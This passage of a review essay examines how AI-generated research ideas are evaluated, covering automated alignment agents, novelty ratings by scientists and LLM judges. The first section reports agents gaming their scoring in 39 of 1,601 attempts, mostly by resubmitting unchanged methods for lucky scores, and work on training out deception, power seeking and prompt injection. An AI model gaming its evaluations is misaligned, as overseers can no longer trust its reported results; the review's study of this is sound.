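When AI agents carry out research ideas, a program can also score the results if success is measured by a number. An idea doesn't have to impress a reader to score well this way, so its success can't be explained by readers seeing depth that isn't there.

### Agents against 28 safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Once another model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about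 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the target on a stronger model's answers.

For each benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to the maximum score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve the model on just one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

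The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, and had to specify a training objective, the data and how to generate it. AI assistants could help them find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission. The 30 accepted ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each one, trained the target model three times with different random seeds and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. Unlike the agents, the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed.

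The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The human figure appears to be an average over several ideas, so the difference between the best agent method and the best human idea is probably smaller.

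### How much of the margin came from the ideas?

For each fault, the agents' winning score was the best of about 150, while people had submitted about four ideas. Even if the scores of agent and human ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be expected to score 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only 1.0. Some of that advantage is real, because trying more methods will turn up better ones, but some is luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that luck would raise its score.

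For deception, there is some evidence that differences in rank at the top of the agents' leaderboard meant little. Chen and colleagues tested four methods from across the leaderboard in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, where a lower score is safer. The winner scored 5.7, much better than a method near the bottom (8.1) but no better than one near the middle (5.4). On prompt injection, a fault in which a model follows instructions hidden in its data, the winner was slightly safer than the middle method (2.1 compared with 2.5).

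The chance to revise probably mattered more than the quality of the first idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. If the human ideas had been poor, their runs should have done worse, unless the agents quickly replaced the ideas. The agents were free to do that, and in a related test on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), five agents that started from five different human ideas had lost the extra variety within about 20 methods. The experiment therefore can't show that human and AI ideas were equally good, but it suggests that comparing ideas after a single attempt underrates the human ones.

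The agents in an earlier study also benefited greatly from repeated attempts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, the agents outperformed human researchers and, after 800 cumulative hours, had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

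### Effective methods can be familiar

These results are good evidence against the view that AI ideas only sound good. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved performance on a benchmark that no agent had worked on. Other AI models checked the agents' papers and code only to enforce the rules, and persuasive writing could not raise a method's score.

However, the scores measured effectiveness, so an old method could score well. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

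The best agent method for deception, Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, had the same core mechanism as the best human idea. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agent's method also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, which taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. A rater could fairly have credited the proposal for that addition, but might also have assumed from the name that the core mechanism was new.

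Chen and colleagues measured novelty separately, using three Claude judges that searched the web for similar work. By this measure, the agents' winning methods were about as novel as the human ideas. The winning method for sycophancy scored 39 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. On one of the two scales the judges used, 21 to 40 meant an obvious combination of standard techniques and 41 to 60 a non-obvious adaptation of known ones.

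The researchers then ran two more searches in which an AI judge rejected any proposal it found insufficiently surprising. The new winning methods had higher novelty scores than the earlier winners, 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking, and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the earlier winner, but the new sycophancy method was worse than its predecessor and barely better than the untrained model. Two cases can't establish how novelty and effectiveness are related. The novelty scores are also still judgments, and the agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit until the judge accepted one.

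Benchmarks can also make a method look better than it is. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. The method was therefore not a general defence against prompt injection, despite its first result.

### The same ideas rated and then run

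Chen and colleagues tested the proposals without first asking experts to rate them, so their study can't show whether high ratings predict success. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, collected both human ratings and results for the same 40 AI ideas. They first reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating models. Their system looked for sets of three blocks that fit together but that no existing group of authors seemed likely to combine. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also chose sets of three, and a fourth group of sets was chosen at random. Claude then wrote up every set using the same instructions, so differences in writing style are unlikely to explain a difference in ratings.

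Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each scored one idea from each source without knowing where it came from. An automated pipeline then refined the same ideas, ran experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into an average rank between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

| Who chose the three blocks | Overall quality of the idea, human raters | Average rank of the report, AI judge |
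|---|---|---|
| The researchers' system | 4.03 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.03 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.68 | 0.495 |
| Random choice | 3.75 | 0.295 |

The same two sources came top in both rankings, but random choice beat Gemini before execution and came clearly last afterwards. Raters may have seen more depth in the random ideas than was there, because Claude could write a plausible proposal around barely related blocks. Random sets are close to decoys, although some may have been good ideas by luck. The evidence is thin, since only one person rated each idea and the difference between Gemini and random choice was 0.07 points. The averages compare sources, so they can't show whether the individual ideas that raters liked best led to the best reports.

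The second ranking is also less objective than a benchmark score, because it relies on an AI judge's assessment of reports that the pipeline wrote. Artiles and colleagues checked this judge against 50 people with relevant training, who each compared one pair of reports. The judge agreed with a person 68% of the time, while two people agreed 58% of the time. The judge was therefore about as good as a typical human reader, but human readers often disagree.

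The pipeline could also change the ideas. Two of Claude's ten original ideas focused on interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally, but eight of the ten final reports did. If an agent can rewrite an idea while carrying it out, a good report may reflect little of the original proposal. In the 2025 human study, the people carrying out the ideas could not change the proposed method.

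Artiles and colleagues also tested novelty without relying on readers. They rebuilt their system using only papers published before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 of the 1.14 million possible sets of three blocks. When it chose sets only by how well their blocks fit together, 762 of its picks appeared in papers from 2025, about 36 times as many as chance would produce. But only 29 of those were new, in that the three blocks had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection. When the system also favoured sets that existing authors seemed unlikely to combine, 453 of its picks appeared in 2025 papers and 40 of those were new, compared with about 12 new ones expected by chance. The system could therefore predict some new combinations, though most of its successes were familiar ones. The test does not verify that the ideas were novel, because two quite different methods could use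 the same three blocks from a vocabulary of only 191, and an old idea could look new if its first version appeared outside the collection.

### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

Many research questions have no benchmark to settle them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this is true of important parts of AI alignment research, where automated work could look compelling but contain serious undetected errors. Someone still has to decide which proposals deserve time, often from the text alone.

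In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can make this choice as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that one researcher scored at least two points higher after discussion, while reporting strong confidence in both scores.

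The answers counted as correct are therefore opinions. Nobody ran the proposals to see which worked better. The 77% estimate for human accuracy is how often those answers matched scores from other researchers who had not joined the same discussion, counting only pairs for which someone had a strong preference. Before discussion and without this selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

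Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. The most common cause, at 23%, was differing expectations about how experiments would turn out, a disagreement that only running the experiments can settle.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, which may be luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of skill. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

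A model could score low on TASTE and still be good at picking successful research, because the researchers may have been wrong. They tended to prefer proposals that seemed newer and harder to complete. Five models judged which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more achievable. Their novelty judgments correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, and their achievability judgments at −0.29 to −0.42. If these researchers also overrated new-sounding ideas, a model could lose marks for correctly preferring a plainer proposal.

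AI proposals can also pass as human work without ranking highly. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship. None of the selectors noticed that a language model had written them. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

### Predicting outcomes

A test of whether anyone can predict an idea's success needs labels based on measured results. Baig and colleagues cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) as an example of this approach, and Chen and colleagues suggest extending it to decide which ideas deserve expensive experiments. Other researchers have used labels that are easier to collect. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but Mahajan and colleagues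 suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research.

*IdeaTaste* measures how closely AI proposals based on literature up to 2025 match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of the human communities. A proposal can score well by anticipating where a field is going, but good ideas that nobody else would have had, the kind Artiles and colleagues were looking for, score badly.

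Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts while using less than half as much computing for its experiments. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the advantage could be slight or very large. The experts' score on each problem came from the best of at least two attempts, which favoured the humans. Because Sherburn supplied the problems, the test does not measure whether a model can choose a question worth asking, which is the part of research taste that a rater judges first.

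## Scientists rating AI hypotheses drawn from their own papers

Raters who don't know a topic well can mistake an old idea for a new one. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, reduced this problem by asking scientists to rate AI hypotheses about the questions in their own recent preprints. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. However, they knew the hypotheses came from AI, and they rated no human hypotheses for comparison.

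### From a preprint to five hypotheses

Bao and colleagues began with 121,640 preprints from after 2023, 68% of them in biology. For each one, OpenAI's o3-mini listed the authors' hypotheses and summarised the background from the introduction. The summary ended with the question the paper addressed, which the researchers call the puzzle.

In one example, the background described conflicting studies of fruit flies. Some had found that gut bacteria shorten life, and others that they extend it or make no difference. The puzzle was why the results conflict. The human authors proposed that the bacteria shorten life on protein-rich diets and extend it on protein-poor ones. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, proposed that the bacteria shorten life by speeding up the age-related breakdown of the gut's lining. This mechanism is clear, but it explains only the studies in which the bacteria did harm, so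 it doesn't solve the puzzle. A knowledgeable reader could easily supply the missing part, perhaps by supposing that the breakdown depends on diet, and then credit the hypothesis with it.

If the background had revealed the authors' hypothesis, a model could have repeated it. To prevent this, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase each of 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times and found that a similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rephrasings. They then discarded any background that contained a sentence above this threshold.

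The filter misses hints more often than restatements. Two annotators checked 300 of the remaining backgrounds. One found no clue to the direction of the authors' hypothesis in 92% of them, and the other in 82%. Nearly all the clues were in questions about how to achieve something, such as how to clear damaged cells after chemotherapy. These questions imply that some treatment can do it.

Twenty-six models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, then proposed as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the human authors had. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. The researchers gave each author five AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible.

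The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 (about 5% of those invited) gave usable ratings. They closely resembled non-respondents in academic age, publications, citations and previous research involving AI, but may have differed in their attitudes to AI, which the researchers could not check.

### What the scales measured

Authors scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how easily someone could test it) and probability (how likely it was to be true). After seeing all five, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to study each one for a new paper.

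The novelty scale was relative to the supplied background, not the scientific literature. A 1 meant that the hypothesis essentially rephrased the background, a 5 meant that its new ideas were expected, and a 9 meant that it stood out by following "an unconventional reasoning path". The scores therefore measure judged novelty, and a hypothesis could get a 9 even if it had already been published.

Participants first had to pass a short test, and one of its questions may have encouraged them to read too much into the hypotheses. They had to choose the more novel of two explanations for poor science results in urban schools. One was large class sizes, which the background already mentioned. The other was that "high-information-density environments" train pupils' brains to favour a "fast-response cognitive mode" and weaken their "slow-reasoning circuits". Participants had to choose the second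 to continue. It is the correct answer by the study's definition, but it also uses the kind of loose neuroscience that made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts in experiments by Weisberg and colleagues.

### A preference for the probable and the familiar

Authors gave AI hypotheses that resembled their own lower scores for novelty but higher scores for feasibility and probability. The lower novelty scores are reassuring because they suggest that authors recognised their own ideas, but this is an easy test. It doesn't show whether they would recognise an idea from a paper they had never read. The higher probability scores could reflect favouritism, but the authors had also studied those hypotheses and might have had evidence that they were true.

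Bao and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each factor was related to authors' willingness to pursue a hypothesis, with the other factors held constant. The regression compared each score with that author's own average, to remove the effect of some authors rating more leniently than others.

| Difference | Change in willingness, on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| One point more probable | +0.31 |
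| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| 0.1 more similar to the author's own hypotheses | +0.13 |
| Author at the top of their field for citations instead of the bottom | −0.16 |

Suppose an author's probability ratings for five hypotheses average 5, and one hypothesis gets a 7. If that hypothesis is average in every other way, the author's expected willingness to pursue it is about 0.6 points above their usual level. Two extra points for novelty would add only about 0.25.

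The novelty coefficient is small but positive. Authors tended to prefer the more novel of two hypotheses that seemed equally probable, feasible and familiar, but they gave novelty much less weight than probability. The survey's wording may also have made the two qualities seem opposed, because it described a probable hypothesis as one that "should be intuitive" and linked high novelty with unconventional reasoning.

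Bao and colleagues call similarity to the author's own ideas the strongest single correlate of willingness. Its coefficient is 1.28, but that compares a similarity of 0 (an unrelated sentence) with a similarity of 1 (an identical one). The coefficient also depends heavily on how a program measures similarity. It rose to 7.9 with a different embedding model and fell to 0.68 when the researchers also subtracted the background that the hypotheses shared. Probability is the more dependable predictor, with a coefficient about 50 times its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty), compared with 11 times for similarity.

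A preference for familiar ideas isn't necessarily a mistake. The question was about the author's next paper, and a scientist can more easily pursue an idea that suits their existing equipment, data and skills.

Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses. The gap between the most and least cited scientists in a field was 0.16 points, even after allowing for their ratings. Most of this came from the social sciences, where the gap was 0.51 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 in the other three fields. Senior scientists did not rate the hypotheses significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability, so they apparently saw about as much in them as junior scientists did. They may have disliked taking ideas from AI, or they may have had enough projects already.

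### LLM judges on the same hypotheses

The authors rated only AI hypotheses, so their scores can't show whether they would have found human ones less novel. The researchers had two LLM judges score both kinds, using 5,000 of the puzzles. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Neither judge's scores for feasibility or probability differed significantly between the two groups.

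The AI hypotheses may have deserved some of this lead. The models were told to be creative and propose untested ideas, whereas the human hypotheses came from completed studies. The background could also have put the human hypotheses at a disadvantage. It came from an introduction that the authors had written to lead up to their own hypothesis, which could make that hypothesis seem expected, and ideas expected from the background scored only a 5 on the scale.

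The judges were also poor substitutes for the authors. Across the judges and settings tested, the correlation with authors' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The judges' scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use 1s and 9s made little difference. When the researchers asked which of two hypotheses was more novel, the judges agreed with the author 53% to 61% of the time. Their answers also changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question.

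The researchers tried measuring novelty by how unpredictable a hypothesis was to each of four small language models. The four models' scores correlated closely with one another (0.84 to 0.94), but their average had little or no correlation with the authors' ratings.

A model trained on the authors' ratings did better. Its biology version was right 69% of the time about which hypothesis an author had scored as more novel. As a rough comparison, independent conference reviewers agree 61% of the time on which of two papers deserves the higher score. But the model learned to predict how novel authors would judge a hypothesis to be, so if authors consistently over-read a certain kind of hypothesis, the model would overrate it too.

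### What the authors knew about the source

The recruitment email told scientists that AI had proposed the ideas, and that in an earlier pilot study some scientists had found such ideas thought-provoking while others considered them "seemingly plausible but vague". The consent page warned that some of the hypotheses might be "intentionally weak". Another page suggested that some might be rephrased from the scientist's own paper, but according to the study's methods section, all five hypotheses came from AI.

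These warnings could have reduced over-reading, since someone who expects vague text may be less inclined to fill its gaps. The warnings could also have lowered the scores of good hypotheses. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the scientists' opinion of a hypothesis from their reaction to its source. An equal penalty on every AI hypothesis would lower the average scores but wouldn't affect comparisons between one scientist's five hypotheses.

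The researchers selected hypotheses for variety. Despite the warning about weak hypotheses, they did not identify any as known to be empty or old, so none served as decoys.

### Experiments that change only the label

An experimenter can isolate the effect of knowing the source by showing people the same text with different labels. The results so far vary with the kind of text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labels shifted people's choices between literary passages by 13.7 percentage points in favour of writing labelled as human. The shift was 34.3 points among 13 AI models. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted comments containing faulty reasoning more when the label named a human author instead of an AI.

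Other experiments found little effect from labels. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label. The labels did not reliably change ratings of originality or creativity. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice to human advice whichever label it carried. However, 31% failed a check of their memory of the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

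According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), which cites work by BaHammam, disclosing that an author had help from AI lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, that would be about 0.7 points, almost as large as the lead AI ideas had in novelty in the 2024 blind comparison. Perceived quality is different from novelty, but a penalty of that size could have hidden the lead if reviewers had known which ideas came from AI.

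The amount of AI involvement also seems to matter. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not penalise papers for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised papers for disclosing that AI had done all the work. Bao and colleagues presented their hypotheses in a way that is closer to the second case. Human scientists may react differently.

None of these experiments showed experts the same research idea under both labels. Most of the evidence suggests that an AI label lowers ratings or has no effect, so if knowing the source changed the authors' ratings, it probably lowered them.

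A label could also affect over-reading by changing how much work readers think went into a text. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers thought stories with a human label had taken far longer to write. A scientist who believes a colleague spent days on a proposal has some reason to assume that an unclear sentence means something, and may try harder to work out what. The same scientist might dismiss that sentence if they believed a machine had written it in seconds. This is speculative, since the belief about effort did not come with higher ratings for originality in the experiment.

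### Do experts penalise novelty?

Some evidence suggests that experts undervalue ideas that depart from earlier work, which is the opposite of seeing depth that is not there. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied an American medical school's grant competition for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 medical researchers scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

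The researchers measured novelty independently of the evaluators' opinions. A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and the researchers calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. They then ranked the proposals by this share.

Scores rose slightly with novelty at first and then fell, mostly among the most novel fifth of proposals, so evaluators apparently liked a little novelty but not a lot. A straight-line fit puts the overall drop from the bottom of the novelty ranking to the top at 2.67 points.

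These lower scores may have been correct. Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random but could not randomise a proposal's novelty, and they accept that highly novel research may have worse prospects on average. The evaluators also scored impact, so they may have recognised that a proposal was new but doubted that it would work.

The study provides stronger evidence that evaluators are more generous outside their own field. An evaluator whose publications were least related to a proposal scored it about one point higher than an evaluator with the most closely related publications would have. Evaluators were assigned at random, so differences in proposal quality can't explain the gap. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more problems in a proposal. An outsider who misses a problem gives the proposal credit for a plan that may not work, which has much the same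 effect as over-reading.

This does not necessarily conflict with the preprint authors' preference for familiar hypotheses, because the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. In the grant competition, the evaluator and the proposal shared a subject, while in the preprint study, the AI hypothesis resembled something the evaluator had proposed. A scientist may judge other people's work in their field harshly and still like an idea that resembles their own.

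### How both errors can occur together

A panel can therefore give too much credit to some ideas and too little to others. In the grant competition, evaluators scored proposals from distant fields more generously and gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The penalty for novelty did not depend on how far the evaluator was from the subject. If some of the highly novel proposals deserved better scores, the same panel made both errors. A stricter criterion would not have solved this, because the panel would have undervalued even more of the good proposals.

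One scientist can also make both errors about a single idea, because judging what an idea contains is different from deciding whether to pursue it. Suppose an author over-reads a vague hypothesis and gives it two points too many for novelty, but also gives it one point too few for probability because the idea is unfamiliar. If the coefficients from the preprint study describe cause and effect, the author's willingness to pursue it will change by

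2 × 0.12 − 1 × 0.31 = −0.07.

The author sees more novelty than is there and is still slightly less likely to work on the idea.

But if the author imagines a convincing mechanism and rates the hypothesis two points too high for probability, their willingness rises by about 0.6 points. Over-reading may therefore influence a scientist's choice of projects mainly by making ideas seem true, an effect that a study using only novelty ratings would miss.

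## Language models as judges of novelty

Most research groups can't have experts rate the ideas every time they adjust an idea generator, so they use a language model as the judge. According to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, they typically build the judge themselves for their own system. The LLM judges in the survey of preprint authors matched the scientists' ratings poorly, and most of those tested on TASTE did no better than chance. Neither result shows whether an LLM judge makes the same mistake as a human reader who sees depth that isn't there.

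### Questions rebuilt from published papers

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested LLM judges on research questions, which are much shorter than full proposals. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 computer science papers published since the start of 2025. All the papers had appeared in a journal or at a conference and were among the 10% most cited in their subfield.

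Papers don't always state the question they answer, so the researchers used language models to reconstruct it. One model picked out the earlier works that had inspired each paper or competed with it. Others summarised the paper's contributions and listed the gaps in the earlier works that its authors had tried to fill. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote questions that connected the gaps to the contributions. Human checkers looked at 50 of these questions and agreed that the corresponding paper addressed each one.

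The published questions therefore have human content but machine wording, which removes one difference in style that complicates other comparisons. But Gemini also had access to each paper's answer, and sometimes included part of it in the question. For example, one question about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, already outlines a method. It asks how a "controlled bias", from a model that scores each reasoning step, could save good drafts that stricter methods would reject.

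Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the same earlier works and wrote five questions for each case. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on three scales. On the non-obviousness scale, 0 meant a trivial follow-up that any reader would propose, and 3 meant a striking angle that the earlier works did not hint at. The judges had to ignore the wider literature, so a question could score a 3 even if somebody had already answered it.

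### Scoring alone and side by side

The judges first scored each question alone. They then scored the published question and one model's five questions together. In both cases, the researchers compared the published question with whichever of the five had the highest score. GPT-5.5 had the best results for non-obviousness:

| Judge | Scored alone: GPT-5.5 wins / ties / loses | Side by side: GPT-5.5 wins / ties / loses |
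|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% / 48.4% / 7.1% | 79.3% / 12.4% / 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% / 49.1% / 7.6% | 53.3% / 39.2% / 7.5% |

Scoring each question separately produced many ties because the scale has only four points and GPT-5.5's best question nearly always got a 2. The judges made finer distinctions when they compared the questions side by side. GPT-5.5's question then won far more often, while the published question won about as rarely as before.

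Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that comparison amplifies the judges' preference for generated questions, but some of the effect comes from the number of questions compared. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, without ties, the published question would come top one time in six, so the best of the other five would beat it 83% of the time. Gemini's 79.3% is below that, so it is not evidence of a preference for GPT-5.5's questions.

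Gemini also didn't favour every model's questions. Against those from Qwen3 30B, a much smaller model, the published question won outright in 39.6% of side-by-side comparisons, more than twice the rate expected from random ranking.

### Two experts and two judges

The researchers then asked two experts to compare the published question with one by GPT-5.5 in 50 cases, without telling them which was which. The first expert found the published question less obvious in 39 cases (78%) and GPT-5.5's in 7. The second chose the published question in 28 cases (56%) and GPT-5.5's in 19. In the same cases, Gemini chose GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek chose it 52% of the time.

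Sinhahajari and colleagues call the GPT-5.5 question the "best of five" but do not say who selected it for the experts. Elsewhere they define the best question by the judges' scores, so the judges probably selected it here too. If so, the experts saw a question that the judges already liked, and Gemini's 82% is again close to what random ranking would produce. The experts chose between two questions, so an expert with no preference would have picked each about half the time. The first expert's preference is too strong to be luck, but the second's could be luck (p = 0.24).

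The experts and the judges agreed as little as 22% of the time. Two raters with opposite overall preferences will rarely agree even if they choose independently, so low agreement alone doesn't show that they saw opposite qualities in the same questions. The last column below shows roughly how often each pair would agree by chance, given how often each rater preferred each source.

| Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance |
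|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

Every pair of raters agreed slightly more often than chance. The experts and judges differed in how often they favoured GPT-5.5, but there is little sign that any two raters, including the two experts, recognised the same questions as less obvious. The study is therefore better evidence that judges and experts have different overall preferences than that the experts could reliably identify a non-obvious question.

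### Questions that imitate a gap

The experts complained that many generated questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier paper. One earlier paper was about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the entering-king rule, which covers games where a king reaches the opponent's side of the board. The published question was how to build tree search, the technique AlphaZero uses to look ahead, into the training of language models. Both experts preferred the published question, but both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

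The researchers first tried to measure narrowness by how closely each question's text resembled the earlier papers. This gave the opposite result, with published questions resembling those papers more than the generated ones. A narrow question can have low similarity because it mentions a detail the earlier paper barely discusses, such as an unusual shogi rule, while a broad one may have high similarity because it reuses the paper's main terms. Text similarity doesn't show whether a question opens a new line of work or proposes a small test of an old one.

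They then asked the judges directly how much each question depended on the earlier paper's own method, data or results. In the 50 cases, Gemini rated the published question less dependent 82% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 90% of the time. The judges could therefore identify narrowness when asked about it, but it did not seem to lower their novelty scores.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness explains the experts' choices, because those choices matched the judges' narrowness scores in up to 76% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule that always picked the published question would have agreed with the first expert 78% of the time and with the second 56%, in both cases more often than either judge's scores did.

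The models' instructions caused some of the narrowness. They required specific questions and prohibited themes from outside the supplied papers, so GPT-5.5 was not allowed to connect AlphaZero with language models as the human authors had. When the researchers removed these restrictions, Gemini's questions became broader, but their average non-obviousness score, which Gemini itself judged, fell from 1.81 to 1.46. Two experts still preferred the published questions, in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases.

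### Why the result differs from 2024

Reviewers in the 2024 blind comparison favoured the AI ideas, but most of the human writers had come up with their ideas on the spot. RQ-Bench used questions from peer-reviewed papers with unusually high citation counts. An expert could prefer those questions to AI questions and still prefer AI ideas to a colleague's quick suggestion.

GPT-5.5 had fewer advantages in RQ-Bench than the 2024 system did. It wrote five questions from a few papers, while the 2024 system chose its ideas from a large pool. The 2024 system's full proposals also gave reviewers more detail to interpret generously than a single sentence does.

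Some experts may also have recognised the published questions, since these came from well-known recent papers in their own fields. That could have made a question seem more important, or more obvious because they already knew the answer. With only two experts and so many differences between the studies, RQ-Bench doesn't show that the 2024 reviewers were wrong.

### Human-like reasons and inaccurate scores

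Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, compared LLM judges with a much larger number of human reviewers. Their benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed, and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models scored 277 of the ideas and explained their scores, using the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers per idea.

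The models' explanations covered most of the reviewers' arguments. For GPT-5, coverage was 90% for arguments about what was already known and 86% for arguments about what was new. These figures may be too high because the formula counts how many of the model's arguments the reviewers' explanation supports, so a model that makes the same point twice can get credit twice. GPT-5 also made about as many additional arguments as the reviewers had made in total.

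Schopf and Färber measured accuracy with macro-F1, which measures how well a judge finds the ideas at each of the five novelty levels without putting other ideas there. GPT-5 had the best result, 17.2 out of 100, but choosing a level at random would get about 18.5. No model correctly identified a single idea as "not novel", and most of the ratings they gave were 3s and 4s.

The best models had an average error of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.86 a judge would get by giving every idea a 3 without reading it. Schopf and Färber find some reassurance in the size of the errors, since even the worst models were wrong by only about one point on average.

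The models may still have ranked the ideas better than these figures suggest, because the benchmark does not measure ranking. A judge that scores every idea one point too high would have a macro-F1 near zero but could rank the ideas well. The reviewers' scores also covered "novelty and significance" together, so a model could lose marks for correctly calling an unimportant idea new.

### Verdicts that change with the instructions

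*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested whether each LLM judge gives consistent answers. It used 154 ideas from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that most reviewers had praised as original and none had called unoriginal. It paired each idea with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt, and asked six models which was more novel.

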